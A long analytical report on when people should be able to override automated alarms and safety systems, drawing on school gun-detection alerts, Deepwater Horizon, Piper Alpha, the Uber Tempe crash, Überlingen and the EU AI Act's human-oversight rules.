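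If the software holds the alert until a reviewer approves it, the other recipients have no message to miss. Once the reviewer has correctly decided to cancel, the remaining risks are pressing the wrong button, at 0.2% in the earlier example, and a software fault. Even if the software wrongly released one cancelled alert in 100, the total risk would be about 1.2%, compared with 54% for the rule. Neither figure includes the chance that a teacher sees something through a window and phones the police.

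The 54% chance that at least one recipient misses a cancellation overstates the chance of an incident like Kenwood, because not everyone who misses one will call the police. If one in five did, the chance of at least one call per cancelled alert would be 14%, which is still much too high to be plausible. Baltimore County has had thousands of alerts since 2023, and at that rate police would have rushed to its schools hundreds of times over cancelled alerts, which would surely have caused an outcry long before Kenwood. Most recipients probably took no notice of most alerts.

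A much smaller risk would still matter in a large district. If one cancelled alert in 2,000 led to a mistaken police call, a district with 2,000 cancelled alerts would have a 63% chance of at least one such call. Staff could follow the rule almost perfectly for two years without any warning that it was about to fail.

### Illustration: should the system escalate by default?

The other comparison concerns the default. Suppose 1% of alerts are real, a false response costs F and missing a real threat costs M. Per 100 alerts, escalating every one causes 99 false responses, at a cost of 99F. Never escalating misses one real threat, at a cost of M. Escalating by default is therefore better only when

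M > 99 × F

The ratio depends heavily on how often alerts are real. If one alert in 1,000 is real, a miss has to be more than 999 times as bad as a false response for responding to be worthwhile. Baltimore County's figure is that fewer than 1% of alerts are real, which puts the ratio somewhere above 99.

M is also easy to overstate. If software fails to report a gunman in a school, somebody will usually phone the police within minutes, so the miss delays the response by only those minutes. If a burglar alarm fails in an empty warehouse, there may be nobody there to phone.

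A veto design with a two-minute hold is an alternative to escalating everything or nothing. A real alert still goes out if nobody acts, so the loss is that of a delay, D, instead of a miss, M. Suppose the reviewer stops 90% of the false alerts and none of the real ones. The loss per 100 alerts is then 9.9F + D, which does not depend on M and is lower than the 99F from escalating everything whenever D is less than about 89F.

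The table illustrates this with invented figures, assigning a loss of 1 to a false response, 20 to a two-minute delay in a real one, and 200 to a miss.

| Design | False responses per 100 alerts | The one real alert | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate at once | 99 | Goes out immediately | 99 |
| Never escalate | 0 | Missed | 200 |
| Two-minute hold, reviewer present | 9.9 | Two minutes late | 29.9 |
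| Two-minute hold, nobody at the desk | 99 | Two minutes late | 119 |
| Wait for approval, nobody at the desk | 0 | Missed | 200 |

The hold works best when someone is at the desk to use it. When the desk is empty, the hold is worse than escalating at once, because the school still gets every false response and real responses are delayed. The 15-second acknowledgement in the fire alarm sequence would remove most of that delay.

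The kind of mistake a reviewer makes also matters more than how many they make. The SPAR-H estimate of about 50% for the hurried safety officer's error rate does not distinguish between kinds of error. If the officer runs out of time on half of the alerts, the hold costs 49.5 + 20 = 69.5, still less than escalating at once. If the officer also cancels half of the real alerts by mistake, the expected cost of each real alert rises to 110 and the total to 159.5. A reviewer in doubt should therefore let the window run out, provided the delay adds little cost.

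It isn't always cheap. For an earthquake warning that gives people only seconds, a two-minute hold would cost exactly as much as a miss.

### How far to trust the figures

The multipliers rest largely on judgement, as Boring and Blackman, who both worked at the laboratory that developed SPAR-H, acknowledge. Experts chose which THERP task best matched each SPAR-H condition. For favourable conditions THERP offered no formula, so the developers inferred multipliers with no direct link to data. For diagnosis under extreme stress, THERP gives an error probability of 0.25, while SPAR-H gives 0.05. Both figures rest on little evidence, since researchers can't ethically make people fear for their lives to count their mistakes. Boring and Blackman also concede that the conditions may not multiply as the method requires, and that using it "does not guarantee valid HEP [human error probability] estimates".

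The conditions also overlap. Laumann and Rasmussen cite research in which analysts' ratings of time and stress for diagnosis tasks had a correlation of 0.67. A short deadline can therefore count twice, once as lack of time and again as the stress it causes. Whaley and her co-authors tell analysts to choose whichever is the main problem. In the safety officer's case, the stress comes from the possible gun and would exist without a deadline, but another analyst might disagree and halve the product of the multipliers.

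A more serious flaw for procedural overrides is that SPAR-H penalizes an ignored procedure much less than a missing one. If no procedure exists, the probability of a diagnosis error is multiplied by 50. If a good procedure exists but staff ignore it, the problem falls under work processes, where the highest multiplier is 2 for diagnosis and 5 for action. Laumann and Rasmussen call this illogical and would apply 50 in both cases. Their version fits alarms much better, because a district's handbook rule about cancelled alerts, however clear, doesn't help a principal who has never read it.

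Laumann and Rasmussen make a similar criticism of the training multiplier, which depends mainly on whether someone has more than six months of experience. They would base it on how often the person has done or practised the particular task. An officer who had spent years at Hawaii's agency would count as fully experienced under the existing measure, but under theirs would have no training in withdrawing an alert, for which they would use a multiplier of 50.

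Errors are also seldom independent, so calculations that assume independence can overstate or understate the risk. All fifteen recipients at Kenwood got the same message in the same format, so if it was hard to notice, they would tend to miss it together. At the extreme, either everyone misses it or nobody does. The chance of at least one miss then falls from 54% to 5%, but in that 5% of cases all fifteen people believe there is a gun. Dependence raises the risk when a mistake gets through only if two reviewers both overlook it. If each overlooks one mistake in ten and they err independently, both overlook the same mistake one time in 100. If the second always follows the first, this rises to one in ten, the same as with a single reviewer.

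Whaley and her co-authors attribute dependence to a shared mindset, in which people hold the same wrong idea of what is happening until new information corrects it. They expect dependence when a second checker stands beside a colleague, knows and trusts that colleague, and doesn't use a form. The one-in-100 figure would be more believable if the second reviewer saw the view from a different camera and wasn't told the first reviewer's verdict.

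Control-room figures also may not fit other workplaces. Reactor operators work in teams, rehearse accidents in simulators and sit in front of the instruments they need. A school principal may get the alert on a phone during dinner, but has a far simpler decision to make, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than SPAR-H predicts. The experiments on time pressure had mixed results and don't supply a conversion factor. Even in the oil and gas industry, HPOG's *QHRA Guidance* lists the lack of error data and the reliance on expert judgement among the practical problems of human reliability analysis.

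Different analysts can also get different answers from the same method. In a study for the NRC, several teams applied each method, which let researchers separate the effects of the method from those of the people using it and identify the steps that analysts apply inconsistently. The commission has since added a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, which its *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) covers alongside SPAR-H. IDHEAS-ECA divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. The coordination category fits cancelled alerts better than anything in SPAR-H's list, because coordination failed at Kenwood.

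A school district could use drills to replace some of these borrowed numbers with its own. Boring and Blackman cite advice that analysts should check their estimates against a plant's history, and drills would give a school a comparable record. The district could send a clearly marked practice alert, cancel it, and record who had seen the cancellation within two minutes. Twenty drills with fifteen people would give 300 results. If 15 of those were misses, the miss rate would be 5%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 8% if the misses were independent. Across that range, the chance that at least one of the fifteen people misses a cancellation could still be anywhere from 37% to 71%.

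## When does switching off the automatic response make things worse?

Some organisations deal with false alarms by switching off the automatic response with an *inhibit* or *bypass*, a setting that lasts until someone restores the function. Cancelling an alert stops one response, usually after somebody has looked at the evidence. An inhibit also stops the responses to dangers that arise while it is on, so a person has to notice each one and start the response by hand.

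The inhibit is a technical override because it works whether or not anyone remembers a rule. But it creates a new task that only a rule covers, which is the main argument against technical overrides. It also reverses the default, so the alarm stays silent unless somebody starts it, as with the presignal feature in some fire alarms. The switch may also remove something useful. The 737 MAX's cut-out switches stopped the faulty software but also disabled the electric motor that could have raised the nose.

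### The general alarm on Deepwater Horizon

On the evening of 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well off Louisiana reached the deck of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded. Eleven of the 126 people on board died. The rig's gas detectors raised alarms at three control stations, but someone at one of them had to set off the general alarm by hand to send the whole crew to their emergency stations.

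Mike Williams, chief electronics technician on the Deepwater Horizon, testified that the general alarm was inhibited because managers "did not want people woke up at three o'clock in the morning" by false alarms (Claims Journal, 2010). Williams also said the inhibit had been in place for a year, according to PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010). *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report Review*, from the trade site gCaptain, defends the practice on the grounds that every alarm still showed on the bridge and that welding smoke or steam from a shower can trigger a sensor. False alarms are a good reason to inhibit a smoke detector in a cabin, but a poor one for keeping the general alarm manual when gas reaches the drill floor.

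Under the rule that replaced the automatic alarm, the officer on watch had to sound the general alarm once two or more gas detectors had gone off, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011). According to the companion volume from BSEE, the federal offshore safety bureau, the first gas alarms came at about 9:48 p.m., while the Coast Guard puts both them and the explosions at about 9:50. The bridge therefore had two minutes at most. One officer turned a camera towards the drill floor to find the source, and the other took a call from the drilling crew about a "well control situation". More alarms kept arriving, and 20 or more eventually showed the highest level of gas. The officer, who later explained that "it was a lot to take in", sounded the general alarm only after the explosions.

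Software could have applied the same rule by sounding the general alarm automatically whenever two detectors registered gas. A single faulty sensor still would not have woken anyone, and the officer would have had one less thing to do in those two minutes.

It is much less clear that an earlier alarm would have saved lives. Four of the dead were last seen in the pump room, where, as BSEE notes, no automatic alarm warned people to leave. But one of the four, the assistant driller Stephen Curtis, had already phoned a supervisor to say that the well was blowing out. Mud had started flowing onto the rig floor at about 9:41, and the drillers could have sounded the general alarm from their own control station several minutes before any gas detector did.

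The Republic of the Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator registered the rig. Its *Deepwater Horizon Marine Casualty Investigation Report* (2011) attributes the disaster to the loss of control of the well and does not include the alarm among its main causal conclusions. The Coast Guard was more critical, and counted the bypassed alarms and shutdowns among the failings that made the disaster harder to prevent or contain.

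Two other arrangements may have mattered more because they affected whether the gas ignited. Detectors in the engine rooms' air intakes raised an alarm on the bridge but did not stop the engines or shut out the air. The officer on watch could have stopped the engines by hand, but had no training or procedure for deciding when to do it. The U.S. Coast Guard thought that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions near the engines. A shutdown would also have cut power to the thrusters that held the rig over the well, and the rig could have drifted and damaged the pipe connecting it to the well. Because both choices carried serious risks, there was a case for leaving the decision to a person, but that person should have had instructions for making it.

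The other arrangement was a true bypass. The blowout preventer was a stack of valves meant to seal the well. Its control panel in the driller's cabin sat in pressurised air that kept gas away from the electrics, and the power was supposed to cut out if the pressure dropped. Opening the panel's doors also triggered the cut-out, and somebody then had to restart the panel, so the crew bypassed the cut-out. The chief electrician had heard that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet did the same. The crew had a point, since a driller fighting a blowout needs that panel to work, but the bypass left nothing to cut the power if gas got in. Investigators never established what ignited the gas, so nobody knows whether this bypass contributed.

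### The fire pumps on Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, burned on 6 July 1988. FABIG's *Piper Alpha Platform*, an entry in the industry group's accident database, reports 167 deaths, including two rescuers. The platform's diesel pumps could start automatically and spray seawater on a fire, but that night they were set to manual.

Staff on Piper Alpha had switched the pumps to manual to protect divers, because a pump that starts without warning can pull a diver towards its intake. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the danger was significant only within about 10 to 15 feet of an intake. Staff kept the pumps on manual whenever divers were in the water, which in summer was about 12 hours a day. An earlier audit had recommended leaving them on automatic unless divers were working near the intakes, which was the practice on the neighbouring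 Claymore platform. In its summary of Cullen's report, the Oil & Gas Journal (1990) says Piper Alpha's practice was unique to that platform and continued despite the recommendation.

Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* explains that with the pumps on manual, somebody had to go to each one and operate a switch beside it. The first explosion came at about 10 p.m., and by about 10:04 workers had abandoned the control room. Two men put on breathing apparatus and set out for the pumps, which were on the other side of the fire, but never came back. About 20 minutes after the first explosion, a gas pipeline from another platform burst and made the fire far larger. Road Safety Education Victoria's *Piper Alpha drilling platform explosion*, a teaching case, adds that the first explosion had damaged the controls so badly that nobody could have started the equipment by hand.

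The Institution of Chemical Engineers' Loss Prevention Bulletin describes the manual setting as putting personal safety ahead of process safety, which means preventing major fires and explosions. That criticism fits the blanket rule, but a diver beside an intake did need protection. The mistake was leaving the pumps on manual for much longer than divers were in danger.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the pumps fail to start automatically in one fire out of 100, and people sent to start them by hand fail half the time. If the pumps are on manual for half of each day, the average chance that they don't start is

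(0.5 × 0.01) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.255

That is about one fire in four. If staff use manual only while a diver is near an intake, for perhaps 15 minutes a day, or about 1% of the time, the chance is

(0.99 × 0.01) + (0.01 × 0.5) = 0.015

The divers are as safe as before, and the pumps are nearly as reliable as if nobody had ever touched the setting.

Working pumps might still not have saved Piper Alpha. The explosion probably damaged the water system, and rust had blocked many of the spray nozzles. Other platforms kept sending oil and gas through connected pipelines, which fed the fire, and smoke killed most of the victims whose bodies were recovered. Water could have cooled the pipes and delayed the worst of the fire, perhaps giving some people time to escape, but it couldn't have put out burning gas from a ruptured pipeline.

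### The suppressed brakes in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Uber had limited the car's automatic braking.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled while its experimental system was driving because the two could interfere with each other. Uber's system could also brake, but when it detected an emergency it waited one second before acting, a delay Uber called "action suppression". Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so they used the second to let the software check the hazard or the driver take control.

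| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects an object but doesn't identify a pedestrian | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow the car | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Takes the steering wheel |

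The one-second delay was supposed to give the driver a chance to act, but the software gave no warning until the delay was over. That left a fifth of a second, and most people need more than a second to react to something unexpected. The driver had a real chance only if she was already watching the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named the driver's distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision of its drivers as a contributing factor. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, so nobody else was there to notice that the driver kept looking down.

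The one-second suppression of braking was only part of the problem. When the software predicted the collision, the car was doing 43 miles an hour (19.2 metres a second) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed 19.2² / (2 × 7), or about 26 metres, to stop. Immediate braking would not quite have prevented the collision, but it could have cut the speed at impact from 39 miles an hour to about 17, which people are much more likely to survive. The larger failure was that the software, which had already detected Herzberg more than four seconds before it predicted a collision, kept changing its classification of her. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path.

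Disabling the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking may have mattered more than the delay. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Because Volvo ran the simulations itself, they may overstate the system's performance, but Uber evidently found them persuasive. After the crash, it removed the one-second delay and arranged for the Volvo's emergency braking to stay on while its own system drove.

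### A drug alert that clinicians couldn't dismiss

An obvious response to accidents like these is to make automatic protections impossible to override. Brian Strom and colleagues tested something close to this in a randomised trial published in 2010. The trial is rare direct evidence of what happens when software enforces a rule that staff had been free to ignore.

Hospital software often warns about dangerous drug combinations, but clinicians click through most of the warnings. A trial at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia tested an alert that blocked the order instead. The alert covered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause dangerous bleeding. The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the alert or to usual practice. The researchers called the alert a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians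 who still wanted both drugs could get the order through by contacting the pharmacy.

They counted an alert as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug that had triggered it within ten minutes.

| Group | Alerts | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly hard stop | 194 | 111 | 57.2% |
| Usual practice | 148 | 20 | 13.5% |

The block therefore raised compliance about fourfold. Requiring clinicians to answer an alert, without enforcing the rule, did not raise compliance in another trial by the same team, which concerned warfarin and common painkillers. Half of the clinicians got an alert that they had to answer before continuing, and the rest got an ordinary warning. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that needed an answer and 28% of the ordinary ones.

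The trial ended early because the hard stop had delayed urgent treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. The rule was right for most patients but not for these four, and overriding it took too long. The hard stop was a technical control, but overriding it was a procedure that depended on a busy clinician contacting the pharmacy.

It is hard to say whether the alert did more good than harm, because the trial measured what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled. At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have succeeded anyway, so the block changed about 85 orders. It also delayed treatment four times, or about once for every 21 changed orders, though with only four delays the true ratio could easily be half or double that. If fewer than one in 21 of the changed orders would have caused harm as serious as one of those delays,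 the block made patients worse off overall.

For alarms, this suggests that a hard stop needs a quick way to override it in cases its designers didn't foresee. For example, a clinician could state that treatment was urgent and give the drug at once, while the software notified a pharmacist to review the order within minutes. Some people would misuse the override, but the pharmacist would find out quickly.

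### How to manage a bypass

Banning every bypass can also do harm, so plants with dangerous processes allow bypasses under certain conditions. To see how those conditions work in a simpler case, suppose a school is putting on a play with prop rifles, and its gun detection software would send alerts all evening unless someone bypassed it.

| Safeguard | What the school would do |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | The district's safety office approves a bypass for the stage camera alone |
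| Visible status | Everyone who receives alerts sees "stage camera off until 9:30" on the alert screen |
| Automatic expiry | Alerts from the camera resume at 9:30 unless someone renews the bypass |
| Logging | The software records who asked for the bypass, why, and when it began and ended |
| Compensating measure | A guard with a radio watches the stage and the doors to the hall |
| Restoration test | After the play, staff hold a prop in front of the camera and check that a test alert arrives |

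Someone other than the person the alarm annoys should authorise each bypass, or every bypass will seem justified. Approval also has to be quick, because if it takes a day, somebody will tape over the sensor and no log will record it. The approver should ask for the smallest bypass that solves the problem, which Piper Alpha's managers failed to do.

A bypass is most dangerous to people who don't know about it. In September 2009, seven months before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, auditors found a fire and gas override among several faults displayed on the panel in the driller's cabin. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the faults had disabled the detection system, and neither the driller nor the assistant driller on duty knew about them. A light on the panel showed the status, but people soon stop paying attention to a light that is always on. A better display would show when the bypass began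 and who is responsible for it, and staff would review all active bypasses at each change of shift.

Automatic expiry would have ended a five-year bypass on its first day, or at least made someone renew it. Alarm engineers in process plants call silencing an alarm for a limited time "shelving". But expiry can be dangerous where the automatic response could hurt someone. If Piper Alpha's pumps had returned to automatic at a fixed time, a diver might still have been beside an intake. In such cases, the system should sound a reminder and wait for someone to confirm that the area is clear, so restoring the automatic response again depends on people following a procedure.

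The compensating measure matters most because it protects people while the automatic response is off. IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, requires such measures if a company keeps operating with a safety function bypassed. Under the American code for escape from buildings, if a required fire alarm is out of service for more than four hours in a day, the owner must either evacuate the building or provide a fire watch, people who patrol and look for fires. On Piper Alpha, an equivalent would have been a worker stationed beside the pumps with a radio link to the diving supervisor, though even that worker might have had to flee the first explosion.

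People who take over an automatic function also need practice. Deepwater Horizon's crew held fire drills at the same time every Sunday, and the Coast Guard found that they had never rehearsed a blowout that forced them to abandon the rig. Even with practice, a compensating measure that relies on a person will rarely match the automatic function it replaces, because HSE's typical failure rate for operators is one in ten. Such a measure can make a short bypass acceptable, but not a permanent one.

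Staff can also forget to restore a function after maintenance. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the backup pumps for cooling water started as designed, but two closed valves blocked the flow for the first eight minutes. Workers had apparently closed the valves for a test two days earlier and not reopened them, and a maintenance tag hid one of the indicator lights. The closed valves probably had little effect on the damage to the reactor, but they confused the operators at a critical time. Seeing water flow through the pipe is stronger evidence that a valve is open than a ticked box on a checklist, so staff should test the whole function after maintenance wherever that is safe.

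A log shows which alarms need repair. If staff inhibit the same detector every week because of shower steam, the plant should move it or buy one that steam doesn't set off. It is also useful to count the hours each function spends in bypass, because a pump that is on automatic for only half the day is far less reliable than its specification suggests.

### The weapon detector at Hempfield

Hempfield Area High School, near Pittsburgh, is a recent example of switching off a system with little harm. It was testing Wi-AI, software from the Pittsburgh company CurvePoint that looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. The district was one of about 15 expected to try it, according to Reese (2025), in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*. Sensors near the entrances sent data to the software, which could alert staff by text,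 email or a dashboard.

TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the software had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made Wi-AI its main security system, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said, "It's not near 95%." CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, said that Hempfield had been a test site "rather than an operational deployment", and blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency". The company supports no working installations and has no launch date. The district will get its money back, and Holtzman is open to testing the technology again.

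Even the 95% target may have been too low. If it meant that the software would wrongly flag 5% of students without weapons, a school with 1,000 students would have had about 50 false alarms every morning. Staff would soon have stopped taking them seriously, or switched off the alerts while still believing that the entrance was protected.

Smith fairly describes the project as a test. Hempfield kept its older walk-through detector, OpenGate, in use throughout the trial, so the school could switch the new detector off without needing anyone to take over its work. In Tempe, Uber instead disabled the Volvo's proven emergency brakes while it tested a system that was still learning to recognise pedestrians.

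## What do safety rules and laws require of the human in the loop?

Staff at Hempfield could decide when to switch off their detector, but companies that run reactors and airliners have much less freedom. Regulators in both fields have spent decades working out what the machine does by itself, what a person may stop, and which takes priority when they conflict. Lawmakers have only recently started to address these questions for AI, and their rules are less precise.

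### Nuclear plants: the machine acts first

When the power, pressure or temperature in a reactor passes a set limit, the protection system drops control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. It does this without human approval and without a delay in which someone could veto it. American design rules require automatic protection because some faults would damage the fuel before a crew could work out what was wrong.

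Operators can shut a reactor down by hand at any time, but they have much less freedom to stop a shutdown. Under IEEE 603, an engineering standard that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made part of its rules, a protective action must run to completion once it has started. The International Atomic Energy Agency likewise calls for designs that keep operators from defeating the protection system but don't obstruct correct actions during an accident.

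The Three Mile Island accident shows that operators with the authority to intervene and a working control can still make an accident far worse. The emergency pumps started automatically and sent water into the reactor, but within minutes the operators cut the flow because an instrument reading led them to believe the cooling system was too full. Water was actually escaping through a stuck valve, and about half of the core melted. Plants later rewrote their emergency procedures to list what a crew must confirm before reducing the flow.

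Safety analysts also limit how soon they *credit* an operator's action, meaning they count on someone taking it. German rules allow no credit for manual action in the first 30 minutes after a fault. British regulators expect automatic protection against faults that need a response within about 30 minutes. In the United States, the minimum depends on the fault. For example, the cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the reactor shut down. If a mistake dilutes the boron and the plant relies on operators to stop the dilution, the NRC's review plan calls for them to have at least 15 minutes after the alarm, or 30 minutes during refuelling.

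Crews may act within the first 30 minutes, but the plant has to stay safe if they don't. This rule fits the THERP estimates, which say a crew will almost certainly have the right diagnosis by then.

A company that wants credit for a faster response has to prove that its crews can manage it. The NRC has guidance on this for plants whose operators would have to step in if a software fault disabled the automatic protection. The company first calculates how much time the accident allows. It then estimates how long the task takes, adds a margin for the unexpected, and times several crews in a simulator. The crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and the slowest crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. Analysts at chemical plants also want evidence that the operator can respond in time, and they usually credit an operator with at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

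A school district could run the same test. Suppose it plans to hold gun alerts for 180 seconds, estimates that reviewers need 100, and wants a margin of 40. In five drills, its teams take 70, 85, 90, 95 and 150 seconds. The average of 98 seconds passes. The slowest team finishes before the hold ends but still fails, because its time plus the margin is 190 seconds. The district would have to find out what delayed that team, lengthen the hold, or stop relying on the review. The drills would also need to include pictures of real guns, because otherwise a team could pass by quickly canceling every alert.

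### Überlingen and the rule about who wins

In aviation, people stay in charge until the last half-minute or so before a possible collision. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and a system called TCAS in each airliner provides a backup if they make a mistake. If it predicts a collision, it tells the pilots to climb or descend. The units in the two aircraft coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

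On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations and noticed the danger late. The table follows the timeline in the German investigators' 2004 report.

| Seconds before collision | Controller | TCAS and the crews |
|---|---|---|
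| 43 | Tells the Tupolev to descend | The Tupolev's crew begins to descend |
| 36 | Unaware of the TCAS instructions | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | Repeats the instruction to descend | Both aircraft are descending |
| 13 | Misses the Boeing crew's report | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent |
| 8 | Dealing with another aircraft | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

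The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft, many of them children. Either instruction would probably have kept the Tupolev clear if the other crew had known about it. But the Boeing's crew was following TCAS and the Tupolev's crew was following the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller's screen didn't show what TCAS had told the pilots. Maintenance had also disabled part of the controller's collision warning system and the main telephone system, so colleagues in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't get through.

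The investigators found that the international rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japan Airlines jets had already narrowly missed each other in January 2001 after one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS, and the violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people. Japan had asked the International Civil Aviation Organization to clarify the rules, but the organization had not done so by the time of the crash.

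Since 2003, the rules have clearly required pilots to follow TCAS instructions immediately, even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

This is a procedural rule, since nothing in most cockpits prevents a pilot from disobeying TCAS. It has advantages that the rule at Kenwood lacked. Everybody involved learns the same order of priority, and crews practise it in simulators and use a standard phrase to tell the controller when to stop giving instructions. Some newer Airbus aircraft let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre.

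TCAS gets priority because it has better information in those last seconds. It updates about once a second, while a controller's radar picture may be several seconds old, and it has already coordinated a direction with the other aircraft. With gun alerts, the person usually has better information than the software. A school could sensibly rank a reviewer's cancellation above the alert, and a report from a witness who has seen a gun in person above the cancellation. Both staff and the dispatcher would need to know this order.

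### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The main safety duties in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to *high-risk* systems. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, usually the company that develops a system, from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text on human oversight, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The fourth paragraph lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies this list to a gun alert system.

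| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Know that it confuses umbrellas with rifles |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Look for evidence against the alert |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know what a score of 90% means |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Cancel an alert |
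| (e) | Intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state | Suspend automatic calls to the police |

This wording allows both technical and procedural override. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Building them in is required only "when technically feasible". A button that blocks the message to the police would count, and a page in the manual telling staff not to call might too. A person can "disregard" an output without any built-in control, but somebody has to reach the officers to "reverse" one after a patrol car has left.

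Article 14 limits how much a provider can leave to the manual. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and the oversight as a whole must be effective. A regulator could therefore reasonably argue that a rule in the manual is inadequate when staff have only seconds to remember it. But Article 14 doesn't state this explicitly, and it sets no minimum time or maximum error rate of the kind nuclear engineers use.

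The "safe state" in clause (e) is also hard to define for alarms. A factory robot is usually safe when it stops moving, but stopping a gun detector leaves a school without a warning that staff may be relying on. A better stop control would end the automatic calls to the police but keep sending the pictures to a staffed desk.

Article 14 might not have prevented the Kenwood incident even if it had applied there. The three assigned reviewers could disregard the alert, and they cancelled it. The article's list does not expressly require a cancellation to reach or bind everyone who saw the alert. The Act would not have required a second reviewer either, because its two-person check covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. EU or national law can exempt the police from that check when it would be disproportionate.

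Clause (b) may achieve less than its drafters hoped, since teaching students about automation bias prevented only some of their errors in Skitka's experiments.

### Which dispatch systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Under point 5(d), these include evaluating and classifying emergency calls, dispatching police, firefighters or medical aid, setting priorities for sending them, and triaging emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) and its page of examples, *Essential Services*, show how the Commission would distinguish high-risk systems from others.

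| System | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Ranks emergency calls by urgency and routes responders | High-risk |
| Listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency while a call-taker decides | High-risk |
| Recommends where to send crews during a wildfire | High-risk |
| Prepares weather data that analysts and a commander check before positioning crews | Listed, but exempt as preparatory work |
| Transcribes calls and picks out keywords | Not covered |
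| Forecasts floods or wildfires in general | Not covered |

A system can be classified as high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement can't change. Human involvement is one of the law's requirements for high-risk systems. The Copenhagen software that listened for cardiac arrests would probably count as high-risk, even though dispatchers were free to ignore it.

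The Commission would regulate a call-listening tool that helps to classify the call but not one that only transcribes it, even though both may highlight the words "not breathing" on a call-taker's screen. A provider could be tempted to describe a classification tool as a transcription tool.

Gun detectors are harder to classify because they raise an alert without an emergency call. The draft covers them under point 5(d) only if their makers specifically intend them to decide when or where to dispatch responders. A detector that summons the police automatically would fit that description, but one that sends a picture to school staff, who then decide whether to call for help, might not. An arrangement like the one at Kenwood, which brought armed officers to the school, could therefore fall outside Article 14 unless another part of the Act covers it.

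The Commission presented its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 without a formal timetable for adopting them, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The court has already discounted a nominal human decision under a different law, the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In 2023 the court held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a reviewer's approval of every alert would be weak evidence that a person is in control.

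### When the European rules start

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, which were due to begin on 2 August. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices. Triage software that qualifies as a medical device may therefore fall under the later date.

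If a system is already in use before the rules begin, the rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Suppose a city's emergency call centre and a private alarm company both install high-risk dispatch software in October 2027 and never change it. The city's supplier has until August 2030 to make its software comply, while the private company's software could stay outside the rules indefinitely.

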